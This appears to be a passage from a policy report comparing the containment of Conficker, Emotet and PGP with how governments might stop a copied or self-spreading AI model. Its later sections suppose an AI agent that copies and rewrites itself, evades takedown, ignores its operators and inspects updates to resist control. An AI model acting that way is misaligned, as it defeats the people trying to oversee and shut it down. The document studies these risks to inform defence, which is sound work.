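Authorities and companies have previously had to deal with code running on computers that nobody had a list of. The Conficker worm and the Emotet criminal network each infected at least a million computers. People copied the encryption program PGP so freely that nobody knows how many copies there were.

### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it entered through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a repair in October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared, but by one estimate 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that on 20 November about 3,000 infected computers an hour were trying to enter one research institute's monitoring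 network, and that by 9 am the next day the figure was 115,000.

The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker can control remotely. Each day, the machines used a formula in their code to generate 250 domain names (website names such as example.com) and checked them for instructions. The attacker needed to register only one of those names to control the botnet, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. Researchers soon extracted the formula, which let them calculate each day's names in advance.

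In early February 2009, about 11 weeks after the worm's release, Microsoft, security firms, academics and the companies that run domain endings such as .com and .org formed a coalition to block the domain names the worm would use. The coalition had no special legal authority. The companies running the domain endings registered or blocked the names themselves, and the body that coordinates the internet's names waived its fees. By 12 February, the coalition had registered every name the worm would use for the next ten days.

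Within days the worm's author released a version that could receive updates without using those names. By early March the author had released another version, which let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. From 1 April this version would also choose from 50,000 names a day, under the endings of more than 100 countries. The coalition had less than three weeks to persuade the organisations that ran those endings to cooperate. Most did, though some wanted court orders and a few said their national rules forbade it. China agreed quickly, and some analysts said it took over names that other people already owned, which most governments could not have done without protest.

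The coalition missed two names in March, and nearly a million machines received the new version. The attacker then used those machines to spread fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the software and that police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme in 2011. Nobody knows why the attacker did nothing worse. The coalition may have prevented a bigger attack, but The Rendon Group also considers it possible that the publicity scared the attacker off, or that the attacker never planned one.

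Governments did little of this work. Route Fifty (2011) reports that researchers kept officials informed mainly through personal contacts, and that one person interviewed for the review described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Many coalition members worked on nights and weekends alongside other jobs, which made the arrangement fragile. A few months earlier, a security firm had used the same method against another botnet, Srizbi, but the attackers regained control after about two weeks because the firm could not afford to keep registering names.

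The coalition considered the clean-up its biggest failure. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers were still infected. After six years, nearly a million were, although the attackers had abandoned them long before. Asghari and colleagues studied 62 countries and found that infections in the median country fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

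Several countries had set up national centres that helped internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. These centres had no visible effect on the speed of the Conficker clean-up. Some providers may have decided that cleaning up a botnet nobody controlled wasn't worth the expense, but the machines were still vulnerable to other attackers. About 15% of the internet connections with Gameover Zeus, a newer and more serious infection, also had Conficker.

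### Emotet

Emotet started in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, who used it for theft and extortion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. The American investigation began after a school district in North Carolina lost its network for about two weeks in 2017, so investigators had over three years to prepare before they acted against it on 26 January 2021.

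Authorities from eight countries took part in the 2021 operation against the Emotet malware, which was controlled through several hundred servers around the world. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes their method as new. Police took control of servers instead of only switching them off, then used Emotet's update system to reach infected computers. These computers contacted the servers about every 15 minutes and installed any update they found. Police replaced the update with their own file, which changed the encryption keys and made the computers report to police servers.

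This meant altering software on victims' computers without their permission, so investigators needed legal authority in each country. The FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) relied on a federal rule that lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Foreign police had planted the file, and the bureau sought the warrant only in case a court treated the operation as joint. German prosecutors obtained what Bertram (2022), in *Gefangen im Netz*, calls a "hybrid" order, which combined seizure with technical measures and covered systems that investigators had not yet discovered. Critics in Germany still argued that the federal police had exceeded their powers.

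Private specialists helped throughout. A volunteer group called Cryptolaemus had tracked and mapped the network, and the German prosecutors formally appointed industry experts to assist them.

The police file reached fewer machines than the headlines suggested. Investigators had found about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, apparently including more than 45,000 in the United States. By 19 February, about 2,000 American computers had received the file. Worldwide, police redirected more than 50,000 systems, or about 3% of the total. The true share was probably higher. Investigators had counted IP addresses, which identify internet connections, over almost ten months, and one computer can use many addresses. Asghari and colleagues warn that such counts can be wrong by a factor of ten. Some machines may also have been switched off or already clean.

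The file also contained a timer that, at 1 pm on 25 April, stopped Emotet from running or restarting. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the German police waited so that they could collect evidence and identify victims, who could then clean their systems fully. The file did not remove anything that other criminals had installed through Emotet.

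Emotet returned that November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on computers TrickBot already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). The Hacker News reports that researchers later counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries. That is roughly 8% of the number before the takedown. Emotet became inactive in July 2022 and returned four months later, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* (2022).

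Police had removed running copies, but the operators still had their program and a partner with access to other computers. The same could happen with an AI model if officials wiped every server running it but somebody had kept the weights on a disk. Arrests would help, but suspects are often out of reach. heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation* quotes the head of Germany's federal police as saying that all 20 people wanted after a later operation were in Russia.

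#### Germany's new law

German police have since used takedowns like this several times a year, and in November 2026 parliament gave them a clearer legal basis for them. Reuters' *Bundestag beschließt Gesetz für aktive Abwehr von Cyberangriffen* (2026) reports that federal police may now restrict computer systems, redirect traffic and disable servers abroad. As a last resort, they may delete or alter data on an attacker's system without the owner's knowledge. Opposition parties complained of weak oversight and unclear responsibilities. The upper house has also approved the law, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*.

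This law is one of the few that would let a government remove a hostile program itself when the machine's owner cannot or will not. Two provisions in the government's original bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), could make the law difficult to use against an AI agent. First, the bill limits the powers to attacks that amount to listed computer crimes, and lawyers could dispute whether an agent commits a crime if nobody told it to attack. Second, when police want to enter a private system and collect data without consent, their application must identify the connection or device, so such an order could not cover copies that police had not yet found.

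Such an intrusion normally needs a court order. In an emergency, senior police officials can order it themselves, but their order lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. This is a sensible compromise between speed and review, and the deadline is much shorter than in most American proposals for AI.

### PGP

In June 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypted email so well that governments could not easily read it. He gave it away with its source code. Other people posted it on electronic bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and copies soon appeared abroad. Zimmermann later said he had hurried because a bill before the US Senate urged makers of secure communications equipment to give the government access.

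American law at the time classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In February 1993, about 20 months after the release, the Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. Prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without bringing charges.

Even convicting Zimmermann would not have recalled the program. Using PGP inside the United States was legal throughout, and no official had the authority or the means to delete copies in other countries. The export rules were also easy to get around. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code as a book, because the rules did not restrict printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version's code and rebuilt the program.

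RSA Data Security, which controlled the patent on part of PGP's method, objected that Zimmermann had no licence. In 1994, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began distributing a version that settled the dispute, and asked people who downloaded it to confirm that they were in North America.

Export law did affect companies with business to lose. Netscape, for example, shipped foreign customers a version of its web browser with much weaker encryption. The government therefore slowed the spread of strong encryption through commercial products but did not stop people who wanted PGP from getting it. In late 1996 President Clinton took most commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in 2000 new rules removed most of the remaining restrictions.

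The June 2026 export order worked quickly because Anthropic held the weights of both models. If the company had published them, the government would have been in much the same position as the 1993 investigators.

### Why a large model might be easier to stop

Conficker used so little of a computer's capacity that most owners had no idea it was there. A large AI model needs a server with several expensive chips, so far fewer machines could run it, and their owners would be more likely to notice that something was using them. They would also have more reason to remove it, because it would occupy equipment that costs them money every hour, whereas most of Conficker's victims lost nothing they could see. Companies would therefore probably remove such a model from their servers faster than the 37% a year at which Conficker declined.

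Moving a large model also takes longer. The 1-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Copying it over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, and an internet provider could notice such an unusually large transfer. Copying it between data centres over a connection 100 times as fast would take about 13 minutes.

These advantages shrink as models get smaller. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes. It could be transferred over the same home connection in 20 minutes and run on a good gaming computer. If models of that size become capable enough to be dangerous, they will be able to run on many millions of home computers as well as on servers in data centres, and the owners of home computers are the people Conficker's defenders failed to reach.

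### Why an adaptive system might be harder

Cutting infected machines off from the people who controlled them worked best against both botnets. Conficker did little without new instructions, so millions of machines became fairly harmless even though they were still infected. The same method would work against an AI agent that depends on a hosted model, as long as no other provider would serve it. But an agent that carries its own model can plan without instructions, so cutting it off from its operators might only remove the people who could tell it to stop.

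Conficker's defenders faced a human opponent who adapted. After the coalition's public announcement, the worm's author took about three weeks to produce the version with 50,000 domain names, and the coalition then had about three more weeks to prepare. If an agent could rewrite itself in an hour, defenders would lose that time. AI could help them analyse the new code faster, but they would still have to persuade organisations in 100 countries to act.

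Both responses also exploited the malware's fixed behaviour. Researchers could predict where Conficker would look for instructions, and Emotet installed any update that arrived through its usual channel. An AI agent could vary where it looks for instructions and inspect an update before accepting it. But that flexibility also means today's agents can be misled by instructions hidden in the text they read, which a fixed program would ignore. Defenders might be able to use that weakness.

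The comparison assumes an agent that can reliably copy and rewrite itself, an ability Bengio and colleagues doubted in February 2026. PGP is the closer precedent for an open-weight model that people copy by hand. People who download a model want to keep it, whereas owners of infected computers did not want Conficker or Emotet, even if they were slow to remove them. News of a coming ban could also prompt more people to save a copy of the model, much as the Senate bill prompted Zimmermann to release PGP.

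### What "contained" meant

An official could have described either botnet as contained at some point, but the word would have covered three different results:

| | Disabled | Reduced | Watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Mostly, while the coalition kept blocking names | From at least 5 million machines to nearly 1 million in about six years | Yes, for years |
| Emotet | For about ten months | From about 1.6 million machines to about 130,000 after its return | Yes, through police servers |
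| PGP | No | No, although export rules weakened encryption in some commercial products | No |

Disabling Conficker took ongoing work. ICANN (2010), the body that coordinates domain names, describes a containment period of nearly a year, and the blocking of domain names continued after that. A government that disabled an AI system in a similar way would need staff and money for as long as copies survived, even after the public had lost interest.

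Defenders could watch the two botnets only because infected machines kept contacting servers that the defenders had taken over. This gave them a rough count of the machines, a way to warn victims and a chance to notice if the attackers regained control. A model running on a private computer does not have to contact any other machine. Officials might disable every copy they knew about and see no further attacks, but they would have nothing like the Conficker logs from which to estimate how many copies were left.
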